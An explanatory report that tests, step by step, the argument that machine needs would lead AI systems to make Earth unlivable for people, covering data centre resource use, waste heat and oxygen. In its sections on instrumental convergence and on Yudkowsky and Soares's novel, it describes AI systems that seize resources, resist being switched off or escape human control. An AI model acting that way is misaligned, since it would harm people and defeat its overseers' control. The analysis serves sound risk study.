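# Whether AI systems' non-biological needs set them jointly against human habitat

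## What is the argument that machine needs set AIs against human habitat?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, which need electricity and cooling but not food or air. People can live only within a limited range of temperature, air, water, food supply and land use, which this report calls human habitat. Some writers on AI risk argue that if AI systems became powerful enough to reshape the planet to suit machines, they might make it unlivable for people. On this argument, all AIs would share this aim because they run on much the same hardware, so humanity would face them as a united group.

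That is the argument in brief, and it packs in more claims than it shows. This is normal for the subject. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to take apart 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of them. On existential risk from AI, optimists and pessimists parted mainly over causes and forecasts, and rarely over present facts. One podcast's guest list is an odd sample, and language models supplied the missing premises. Still, it is a good reason to write every step down:

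1. AI systems need different things from people.
2. Serving those needs on a large scale would change Earth.
3. The change would take Earth outside the range in which people can live.
4. AI systems would have an interest in that change.
5. They would share the interest, and so end up on the same side.
6. People would resist, and conflict would follow.

Any of these steps can be false while the others are true. If machines turn out to need mild weather and clean fresh water just as people do, step one is false, but the other steps could still hold. People have human needs, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that human changes to the planet already have the potential to destroy the human species as a side effect. Step two fails if the machines stay few or expand somewhere other than Earth. Step three fails if the change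 is large but survivable. For example, covering every desert with solar panels would alter the planet considerably, but people could still live on the rest of it.

Step four fails if the damage happens but no AI has a stake in it. Step five fails if every AI wants more chips and power, but only for itself. A chip that one AI is using is unavailable to the others, so this shared want could just as well make them enemies. Step six may fail because people might not resist at all. Critch and Krueger allow for the possibility that humanity goes extinct through a process it could have stopped at any point but never did.

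A long chain of argument is weaker than it sounds. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance (the 80% is only an illustration). But the physical danger doesn't depend on every step. Serving machines on a scale that made Earth uninhabitable for humans would kill people whether or not anything intended it. The claims about interest, alliance and resistance add that this danger is a conflict between AIs and humans. Refuting those claims would show that AIs are not humanity's united enemy, but it would not show that anyone would survive.

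Critch and Krueger argue for the physical half of the argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, a certain air pressure and temperature, low radiation, an absence of poisons, and complicated food. A large enough change in any one of these would kill them, whereas machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that most possible future states of Earth would be lethal to humanity, and that an AI technology able to transform the planet unstoppably would probably be lethal too, unless people put effort into making it safe. They compare it to picking an arbitrary planet and hoping to breathe there. The comparison depends heavily on the planet being arbitrary, but AI systems would start from the Earth that exists, and the people building them have to live on it. Critch and Krueger grant that the odds depend on how much care those people take, and they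 decline to estimate how much would be enough.

### Needs, interests and goals

Steps one and four are easy to confuse because people mostly want what they need, but a machine can need something without wanting it. A mine pump, for example, needs power to run but wants nothing. A need here is a condition without which a system stops working or cannot grow, whether or not it wants anything.

Suppose the pump is now wired to a controller that chooses actions by how dry they will leave the mine, and that one of those actions is ordering more diesel for the generator. The controller has a goal, meaning an outcome it chooses its actions to bring about, which here is a dry mine. It also has an interest in diesel, meaning a stake in there being some, because diesel serves the goal. The pump's need for power is unchanged, but the controller's interest in diesel lasts only as long as its goal. If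 the goal is a dry mine until Friday, the controller has no interest in Saturday's fuel, even though the pump will still need power on Saturday.

We cannot tell what AI systems want just from what they run on. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophy paper on the motives of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) notes that an artificial mind need not care about food, air, temperature, energy expenditure or bodily injury for their own sake. Such a mind would not miss the air, which could be bad for people, but it may be just as indifferent to its own upkeep, unless upkeep helps with something else.

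AI systems would also have to grow in number to make Earth uninhabitable for humans. Keeping a pump running takes a steady supply of power and an occasional spare part, about as much of both in the hundredth year as in the first. But if the number of pumps doubles every three years, after thirty years there are about a thousand times as many, drawing a thousand times the power. Likewise, a population of AI systems that stayed at today's size would keep using resources at a level people already live with, however odd its needs.

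Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an AI far beyond human ability, with no competitors to worry about, would stop once it had enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality. More hardware would let it think faster and for longer, and it could use more matter for backups and defences. Once self-copying spacecraft exist, a single launch could open up much of the universe, so getting more would take less and less effort. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to keep checking that it had made 32. Bostrom says this holds only if the checking sacrifices nothing the AI cares about and the AI has nothing better to do.

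### Where the fourth step comes from

Those reasons for growth are part of a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, which is usually used to support step four. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals would all seek resources and continued operation as means to those goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, describing "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted".

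*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has reason to improve itself, because better algorithms mean better chess. It has reason to protect its goal, because if the goal changed, all its later behaviour would serve something other than good chess. It also has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Finally, space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt.

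Bostrom defined this more precisely. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He also disliked the word "drive", observing that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one serves most of the aims that people in modern societies have. The example also shows that convergence depends on circumstances, since people file returns because they live under a tax authority. Anyone arguing that AIs would seize resources therefore has to specify what circumstances the AIs would be in.

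The robot's electronics have almost nothing to do with its reasons for gathering energy and matter, since a human chess fanatic with enough power would have the same reasons. Its non-biological needs matter because they remove a limit. The human has to stop before the air becomes unbreathable, but the robot doesn't have to unless it cares about people who breathe or still depends on them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put this sort of indifference into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is by the agent's own standard, which adds up a separate score for each region:

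U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Let people live in one such region, and let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any outside resources. Suppose that some course of action in the human region pays back whatever resources it uses, as a solar panel does, and that the surplus would let the agent score above u. Then every optimal plan includes taking resources from the human region. A little concern for the region does not protect it. If the most that its state can matter to the agent is Δ, the agent still takes the resources whenever they lift the total elsewhere above u + Δ.

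In the worked example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use that energy to flip a bit somewhere else from 0 to 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others. In a region that doesn't count toward the goal, the agent burns all the bits or all but one.

The theorem is weaker than the example. It establishes only that the agent does something in the human region that yields resources, and building one solar panel would be enough. The agent strips the region in the bit universe because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume there are enough unflipped bits elsewhere to use up all the energy the region can provide. They also assume that the agent is a perfect maximiser, that it stands outside its own environment, and that it can predict the outcome of its actions around other agents, and they acknowledge all of these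 limits.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a good answer to the common objection that AIs would find more plentiful resources in space. An agent would still have reason to take Earth's resources unless doing so used up more than it gained. By the same reasoning, the agent in their model trades with people as long as trade gains it more than force would. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. By those figures, everything alive on a patch of ground holds about as much energy as ten days of its sunlight. Such an agent would therefore seek mainly the land and the sunlight, and a forest would obstruct its use of both.

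Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this outcome infrastructure profusion. A short reference entry, *Infrastructure profusion*, defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. Even a harmless goal could lead to this. In a stock example, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, consumes Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof.

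This scenario includes the change to Earth, the loss of human habitat and the AI's interest in both, but not step five. Getting from one AI that wants the planet to many AIs that want it jointly takes a separate argument. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion concerns what he calls a singleton, a lone superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that competition brings strategic complications "we do not currently fully comprehend".

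Step four also faces objections. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, objects that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and attributes the urge to dominate to natural selection in one species of primate. He is right about intelligence, and Bostrom agrees with him: the same 2012 paper argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But the chess robot seeks resources without any urge to dominate, because more resources always serve its goal a little better. The question is whether real AI systems would have goals of that kind. The post mentions some that would give much less reason to build, such as goals that have short time horizons or need few resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory, finds that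 an agent with randomly selected desires does lean towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. This tendency is much weaker than a drive to take over the whole planet.

### Three routes to the same harm

In the argument so far, the AI works out what it stands to gain and acts on it. Bostrom's clearest example is an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, which cooperates with people while that yields more digits and attacks them once it expects to get more by destroying them. This version of the argument depends on what AI systems want and, if there are many of them, on their wanting it jointly.

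Human habitat could also be lost without anyone planning it. Critch and Krueger give the example of a virus that kills a large animal. The virus takes cells apart for material to copy itself, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus can do this without being cleverer than the animal, as long as it gets past the immune system. Machines that copied and maintained themselves might spread across Earth in the same way, because the kinds that spread become common. Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that this selection would drive the environment towards what machines need, whatever they intend ("substrate" means the physical material a mind or program runs on). This argument does not presuppose anything close to a rational agent, though Critch and Krueger remark that Bostrom's seems to.

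Markets could also lead AI systems to damage human habitat. Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that, ten years on, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they do now. This might be wonderful, but if polluting industries sped up the most, the physical environment could collapse quickly. They suggest that handing work over to large numbers of capable AI systems might have a similar effect. In Critch's related "production web" scenario, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need or serve people. Neither scenario requires any person or machine to want pollution, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

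## What do AI systems need from their surroundings, and how far do people need the same?

All three of those routes assume that machines and people have different needs. The easiest way to test this is to list the needs of a data centre, the kind of building where AI systems run.

AI systems' most immediate need is electricity, because their chips stop the moment it fails. The usual figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy demand from AI* puts the world's data centre use at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, roughly 1.5% of all electricity. A later IEA analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also store files and stream films, but it is the fast-growing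 part. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

Data centres still take in much less energy than people eat. Their 485 TWh a year is a steady draw of about 55 gigawatts, while eight billion human bodies, at roughly 100 watts each, need about 800 gigawatts from food.

How fast that changes depends partly on what people use AI for. The energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and the IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But a model can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query takes when it generates video, reasons at length, or carries out a job by itself.

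Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat inside the building. By 2027 a single rack, a cabinet of servers the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA compares the heat that must be removed from a rack to the heat from 30 gas boilers. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the chips need something cooler nearby. It can still be warm, because many processors run safely at 80 °C or more. Some liquid-cooled systems take in water at 45 °C.

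Air carries heat away less well than water does, so air-cooled servers have stricter temperature requirements. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines most equipment makers follow, recommends supplying servers with air at 18 to 27 °C, a range that would also suit an office. For its most tolerant class of ordinary servers, it allows 5 to 45 °C. Damp air speeds up corrosion and very dry air lets static electricity build up, so ASHRAE also limits relative humidity in a well-controlled data centre to between about 8% and 80%. Dust, salt and sulphurous gases damage circuit boards and are also bad for people's lungs.

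Many data centres evaporate water to carry off heat, though computing itself doesn't require water. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes about a litre and a half. If every data centre had shed all its heat by evaporation in 2025, they would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres that the world's farms, factories and homes withdraw each year. Actual use on site is lower, since many data centres cool with outside air or sealed loops of liquid, which save water but may use more electricity. Power stations also use water. Data centres' share of water use can be large in a dry town even though it is small globally.

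Data centre buildings take up little land, but their power supply can take up much more. A solar farm in a sunny place yields around 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. Supplying the 950 TWh that data centres are projected to use in 2030 entirely from solar would therefore take about 11,000 square kilometres, the area of Jamaica, which is too little to threaten human habitat.

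Data centres also need network links. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and users reach the finished model through fibre-optic cable. A data centre cut off from outside networks would keep running, but it could do very little in the world.

Without new chips it would run down more slowly. Operators usually replace servers after five or six years, and they currently can't get all the parts they want. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. These bottlenecks are why the IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed from the 945 TWh of a year earlier, despite booming investment.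 Machines' most obvious unmet need today is for more of the industrial economy that people built.

### What making the hardware takes

The needs of machines look most hostile to life in manufacturing. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* is a lay summary of an argument by the philosopher Forrest Landry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It says that silicon-based reactions need more heat, a wider range of pressures and more of the chemical elements than the carbon chemistry of living things, and infers that artificial life would have to live in a different ecosystem from ours.

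The chemistry is broadly right, and nobody could live in the conditions used to make chips. Smelters extract silicon from quartz at around 2,000 °C, and crystal growers melt it again at just over 1,400 °C. Chipmakers then heat thin slices of the crystal (wafers) in furnaces at about 1,000 °C. To change how the silicon conducts, they add traces of other elements, often from arsine or phosphine, gases that can kill in small doses. Between steps they rinse the wafers in water far purer than tap water, and the most advanced machines print their patterns in a vacuum.

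But people work a few metres away from it. The furnaces and gases are inside sealed equipment, which stands in a cleanroom, a hall with heavily filtered air at about 21 °C. Temperature and humidity hardly vary, because even a slight expansion of the materials would misalign the patterns. Technicians wear suits mainly to protect the wafers from their skin and hair.

Chipmaking equipment would be sealed even if no human ever came near it. An open furnace wastes heat, and arsine that leaks into the hall can't be used to treat silicon. A manufacturer who tried to keep a whole landscape at 1,000 °C would use an enormous amount of energy and get worse chips. So the need for high temperatures inside a factory's equipment doesn't imply a need for a hot planet, and we can infer very little from the conditions inside the equipment about what the factory needs outside it.

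Waste is a better reason to worry. Sealing a factory keeps dirt off the product, but the heat and used chemicals still have to go somewhere. Some of the fluorine compounds used in chipmaking trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and others persist in water for a very long time. Companies treat their exhaust partly because the law requires it and partly because they have neighbours. Machines running their own factories would not need to poison their surroundings, but they might have neither of these reasons to avoid it.

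### Where the ranges overlap

The table compares people with the computers that exist now. The figures are approximate, and special equipment can go well beyond most of them.

| Condition | People | Computers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | With clothes and shelter, from far below freezing to dry heat in the mid-40s °C | Air-cooled servers: 18 to 27 °C recommended, 5 to 45 °C for the most tolerant ordinary class | Large |
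| Oxygen | About 21% of the air at sea level; below about 10%, people pass out | None for computing, though gas-fired power stations burn it | Machines tolerate our air but don't need it |
| Water | A few litres a day to drink, and far more to grow food | None for computing; often used for cooling, and essential in chipmaking | Partial, and both may want the same supply |
| Pressure | Permanent towns exist up to about 5,000 metres, at roughly half of sea-level pressure | Ordinary air-cooled servers: up to about 3,000 metres; spacecraft computers work in a vacuum | Large for ordinary servers |
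| Radiation | A sudden dose of 4 to 5 gray kills about half of those exposed, if untreated | Ordinary chips often survive ten times that, but single particles can corrupt their data | Both do better with little |
| Food | Plants and animals, every day | None; electricity instead | None, though crops and solar panels both use land and sunlight |

The pressure row shows, surprisingly, that ordinary servers fail before people do as the air thins. Thin air carries away less heat, so above about 3,000 metres a fan may not cool the chips reliably. Engineers designed these servers for rooms that technicians walk into, at altitudes where most customers live. Much of the overlap in the table comes from design choices like that, and engineers build computers that work in orbit when they need them.

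This makes it easy to confuse what machines can tolerate with what they need. The essay *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* does so when it says that the hardware of an AGI "is robust over and needs" far more variation in heat and pressure than human bodies can take. A diver's watch works 200 metres under the sea but doesn't need to be there. Similarly, hardware that tolerates a wide range of conditions can also run in the narrow range that suits people, and nearly all of it does.

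Food is the clearest real difference. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) emphasizes that people have to consume other living things for energy and AI does not. He thinks this dependence gave people their taste for zero-sum competition, and that an AI without it would tend towards negotiation. He may be right, but an AI that doesn't eat has no need for farmland as farmland, and it still needs a source of electricity.

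Step one of the argument therefore holds for food and breathable air, but it mostly fails for temperature, at least with today's hardware. For the rest of the table, it is more accurate to say that machines need less than people do. This is somewhat reassuring, because machines can run in conditions that suit people, but they could also keep running long after conditions stopped suiting people.

### Would machines want the oxygen gone?

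A stronger version of the argument is that our air harms machines, because oxygen corrodes metal. Detailed arguments for this are hard to find. The clearest named source is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, interviewed in Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*. He imagines future machines thinking "this oxygen is bad for our circuitry, let's get rid of it" and inadvertently wiping people out, much as he kills bacteria when he walks across a carpet.

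It was a passing example. His paper on the same subject, *The Artilect War*, says godlike machines might exterminate people as pests, but it never mentions oxygen. The war it predicts is between humans who want to build such machines and humans who don't. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* also claims, in half a sentence, that artificial life forms "would rather prevent oxygenation (rust)".

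Servers may be more reliable in an atmosphere people can't breathe. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran several hundred servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. They failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. Microsoft's engineers suspected that this was partly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and partly because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

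Even if nitrogen accounts for the whole benefit, the remedy was to fill one cylinder with it. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. To lock it all up by reacting it with iron, machines would need about 2.3 tonnes of iron for each tonne of oxygen. At the present rate of world steel production, making enough iron for all the oxygen would take around one and a half million years. A much larger machine industry could work faster, but it would still have to use up metal to protect other metal from rust.

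Making and powering machines also takes oxygen. Chipmakers heat silicon wafers in it to grow a thin insulating layer of silicon dioxide. Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are turning to on-site gas turbines, which need air to run, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these to be powering data centres by 2030. This isn't a lasting protection for the atmosphere, because a future machine economy might give up gas and could store the oxygen its factories needed in tanks. Still, preventing rust isn't a strong enough motive to show that machines would strip the atmosphere.

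### Lovelock and the cool planet

If the needs of machines and people overlap most on temperature, the same weather should harm both, and so far it has. In July 2022, when Britain passed 40 °C for the first time on record, cooling systems failed at London data centres used by Google and Oracle. In February 2021, a winter storm left Texas so short of electricity that Austin's utility cut off its large industrial customers, and Samsung's chip plant there was shut down for weeks.

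The same year, Taiwan had its worst drought in decades. Chipmakers brought in water by tanker, and the government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland to save water for homes and industry. Farmers and chipmakers needed the same water, so the shortage put them in competition.

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, thought that a shared need for a cool Earth would keep the peace between people and machines. The hypothesis holds that living things regulate Earth's climate and chemistry in ways that keep it habitable. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI would give rise to self-made electronic beings far more intelligent than people, which he called cyborgs. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) says that "initially at least" these beings will need people and the whole organic world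 to keep Earth cool. He concludes that humans and machines will not go to war, because each needs the other.

Lovelock argued that the sun has grown brighter over Earth's history and that living things have offset the extra heat, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. They also cool their surroundings directly. In his example, reported by the NZ Herald, a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. Lovelock held that silicon-based cyborgs couldn't keep the planet cool by themselves, so they would have to look after the organic life that can.

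The machines would care because heat could destroy them too. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from *Novacene*, Lovelock sets the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47 °C. He argues that if the sea surface reached the 40s, it would release enough water vapour, a greenhouse gas, to cause further warming and further evaporation. At an average of 47 °C the planet would be starting to become like Venus, and "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment". The limit therefore depends on how an ocean planet responds to heat and has little to do with the temperature at which a chip fails. *Gaia's Fever* doesn't derive the exact figure. Lovelock noticed 47 °C on weather maps in the summer of 2018 and also gives it as roughly the highest temperature people can live with.

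A local peak of 47 °C is very different from a global average of 47 °C. Baghdad can reach that temperature on a summer afternoon and be mild in winter. Earth's average is about 15 °C, and an average far below 47 °C would already make much of the planet too hot to live in. Machines that tried only to stay below Lovelock's limit could let the world warm by 20 degrees and still be 12 degrees under it. Lovelock suspected that 30 °C might be a tipping point towards further heating, but even if machines kept the world below that, the heat could still kill a great many people.

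Lovelock also sets only an upper limit on temperature. Cold is good for computers, and he wanted to keep Earth "as cool as possible". He admired how living things had brought carbon dioxide down to 180 parts per million about 18,000 years ago, during an ice age. People lived through that ice age, but there were far fewer of them to feed than today's eight billion.

Even the right temperature wouldn't necessarily save people, because forests and ocean plankton do most of the cooling. Lovelock told Science Focus that humans' function is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". If so, the cyborgs would take over that function, since he expects them to be far more intelligent than we are. Machines would then have hardly any reason to protect people, though they would still have a reason to protect trees and algae.

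Cyborgs might not always need trees, either. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports Lovelock's suggestion that they could cool Earth by covering large areas with mirrors, which could make the trees unnecessary. In *Novacene*, people might still survive because cyborgs find them interesting. The Economist notes that the book's cyborgs may exhibit live humans as Londoners display plants at Kew Gardens. But cyborgs could keep people alive this way in a very small area, without leaving the rest of the world habitable.

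Lovelock thought the cyborgs might later remake Earth to suit themselves, with photovoltaic plants and trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote, and he imagined that the cyborgs wouldn't grieve over humanity's passing. So even in the best-known argument that machines would share our interest in a cool planet, that shared interest may be temporary. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whom Powell also quotes, objects that forecasts like this rest on untested answers about how brains work and what consciousness is. His objection applies to both the peaceful early period and the lethal later one.

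If the green plants were gone, people would starve long before they ran short of oxygen. Oxygen levels would fall slowly, rather than plummet as Powell describes, because all the dead plants in the world could use up only a small fraction of the air's oxygen as they rotted.

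## How much machine growth would make Earth unlivable for people?

Machines need less than people do, so machine growth could kill people and leave the machines running. Critch and Krueger argue that most possible future Earths would be lethal to people, and they call this the human fragility argument. They admit that each route to an unlivable Earth is unlikely. But people depend on many conditions at once, and losing any one of them would be enough to kill them. If eight conditions each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one would be about 34%.

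Counting possible Earths shows what is likely only if the future resembles a random draw from them, and Critch and Krueger accept that care could change the odds. They write that survival is "not logically impossible" if the makers find limits that keep people alive and enforce them permanently. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which implies that a complex, tightly coupled world would eventually fail catastrophically. But they also mention studies of highly reliable organizations, which suggest that good managers can run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

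Growing machine industry would change some of Earth's conditions a lot and others very little. Every machine gives off heat, and solar-powered machines need land to collect sunlight, but there is no obvious industrial reason to alter the air pressure. So it makes more sense to take the conditions one at a time and ask how much industry it would take to make each one unlivable for people.

### Waste heat

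The energy that any machine uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so if industry adds a steady flow of heat, Earth warms until the extra radiation balances it. Climate scientists' central estimate is that Earth radiates about 1.16 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, once clouds and water vapour have adjusted. Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so one degree of warming takes roughly 590 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) of added heat.

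Data centres drew 0.055 TW in 2025. They would have to grow about 10,700 times to warm Earth by one degree with their heat alone. That would take about 60 years at the 17% growth rate of 2024 to 2025, or about 13 years if they doubled every year. These are very long extrapolations from one year's figures. The International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, and at that rate one degree of warming would take nearly 70 years.

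One degree doesn't make a planet unlivable, of course, and greenhouse gases have already warmed Earth by more than that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a peer-reviewed paper on how long a planet can host a growing technological civilization, use three higher thresholds. A fast rise of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 °C, large parts of Earth would be too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its water. They work out the warming with a simple formula:

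ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1

Here T₀ is Earth's present average temperature (288 kelvins, or 15 °C), ΔT is the warming, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of that sunlight Earth reflects (about 0.3). The exponent is ¼ because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Humanity's energy use now produces about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts per square metre of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added.

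With these numbers, reaching the three thresholds takes about 10,000, 22,000 and 88,000 TW. But the formula leaves out the way a warming climate amplifies itself, so it requires 3.3 watts per square metre for the first degree, nearly three times the estimate above. Balbi and Lingam say their warming figures are probably too low for this reason. If each degree takes only 1.16 watts per square metre, six degrees takes about 3,500 TW, which is more than 60,000 times what data centres use today and about 170 times what humanity uses for everything.

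The disagreement matters less than it seems, because exponential growth quickly covers a factor of three. Anything that doubles yearly triples in 19 months. Even in Balbi and Lingam's model, going from the 6 °C threshold to the 42 °C one takes only three more doublings. They conclude that energy use growing by 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of when the growth began, and that making machines ten times as efficient would only delay this. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who had already calculated in the 1960s that, at the growth rates of the time, heat produced by humans would be comparable to heat from the sun in under two hundred years.

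A planet can also avoid this limit by reflecting more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam hold Earth's reflectivity fixed, but reflecting about 3% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would cancel 3,500 TW of heat. Someone would need a reason to build the mirrors and maintain them for as long as the heat lasted. Machines that overheat might also have reason to cool the planet, but they could stop at a temperature that suited them and was still too hot for people.

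### Some shorter countdowns

Two recent papers apply this kind of calculation to AI and get more alarming results. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and find that growth of 15% a year would reach it in 67 years. The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres, but they apply it to all the energy people use, about 20 TW. Starting from data centres' actual power use would add nearly 40 years. Their result also requires a starting surface temperature of about −18 °C, which Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Using the real temperature of 15 °C shortens the time by about five years. Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company, and the paper also discusses collecting energy beyond Earth.

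*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) notes that people would be dead well before the sea boiled. It adds that a sector growing at 15% needs energy to build new data centres as well as to run them.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. This speculative essay has a symbol for the most heat Earth can take before ecological collapse, but doesn't estimate its value. The sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, gives a countdown of 6.5 years. To calculate it, Zhu and Zhu divide the heat needed to warm Earth another 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above its preindustrial temperature, by the rate at which Earth is now gaining heat.

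The division is correct, but nearly all of the heat comes from the greenhouse effect. Earth is gaining about 690 TW, and data centres release less than a ten-thousandth of that. Zhu and Zhu themselves call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Warming of 1.5 °C would do a lot of harm, but it would not make Earth unlivable.

Their paper does give a useful estimate of how much heat it takes to warm the whole climate system, oceans included, by one degree. The terawatt figures above are for a planet that has fully warmed, but the oceans warm slowly. If machine heat doubled every year, this lag would delay the first degree by about four years at most.

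### Why the source of the energy matters

Coal, gas and uranium hold energy that would otherwise stay in the ground, so using them adds heat. Fusion would also add heat, because the hydrogen in seawater doesn't fuse by itself. Power stations also produce more heat than electricity. A typical nuclear station produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

Solar panels leave Earth's total heat roughly unchanged. They capture sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, and the electricity they produce turns into heat somewhere else. Zhu and Zhu call solar power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. Balbi and Lingam are more careful, because dark panels over bright ground absorb light that would have gone back into space.

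Desert sand might reflect 35% of the sunlight that falls on it, and a solar panel 10%. Of every 100 units of sunlight, the sand absorbs 65 and the panel 90, so the panel adds 25 units of heat. If it turns 20 units into electricity, the added heat is slightly more than the electricity produced. On dark ground, such as a forest, the added heat would be close to nothing. Solar power in deserts therefore heats the planet less than half as much as nuclear power does per unit of electricity. In Balbi and Lingam's model, an Earth covered entirely in perfectly black panels would be about 27 °C warmer, and there would be nowhere left to grow food.

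### Boiling the oceans

The best-known story about machine heat is the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. In it, a superintelligence escapes human control and develops fusion power. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's review of the book, fusion plants multiply until the oceans boil away and Earth is too hot for people but still tolerable for factories. The heat is an unintended side effect of the AI's growing infrastructure.

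On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible (*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*). They say the technologies in it, including "boiling the oceans as coolant", are all speculative in a sense.

Seawater contains enough fuel to boil the oceans. Heating them to boiling point and turning them to steam would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, and by Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the deuterium in seawater (the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily) holds about 4,000 times that. Even at a power equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs, supplying that energy would take around a thousand years. The ocean is also a poor place to dispose of heat permanently, because steam releases its heat when it condenses, and the planet still has to radiate that heat into space. People would die at a small fraction of the power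 in this scenario, whether or not the oceans ever boiled.

For the physics, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), a study of how quickly tiny self-replicating robots could eat Earth's ecosystems. Freitas treats heat as one limit on their speed, since he expects such robots to use about 100 million joules for each kilogram of material they convert. Earth's living matter has a dry mass of about a trillion tonnes, and converting it within a year would release around 3,500 TW, the six-degree figure given earlier. Slower conversion would heat the planet less but give people longer to respond. Freitas thinks the most important limit is "our determination and readiness to stop them".

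### Removing the oxygen

Making enough steel to bind all the oxygen in the air as rust would take one and a half million years at today's rate, but about 20 years if output doubled every year. The long timescale therefore wouldn't protect people if output grew quickly.

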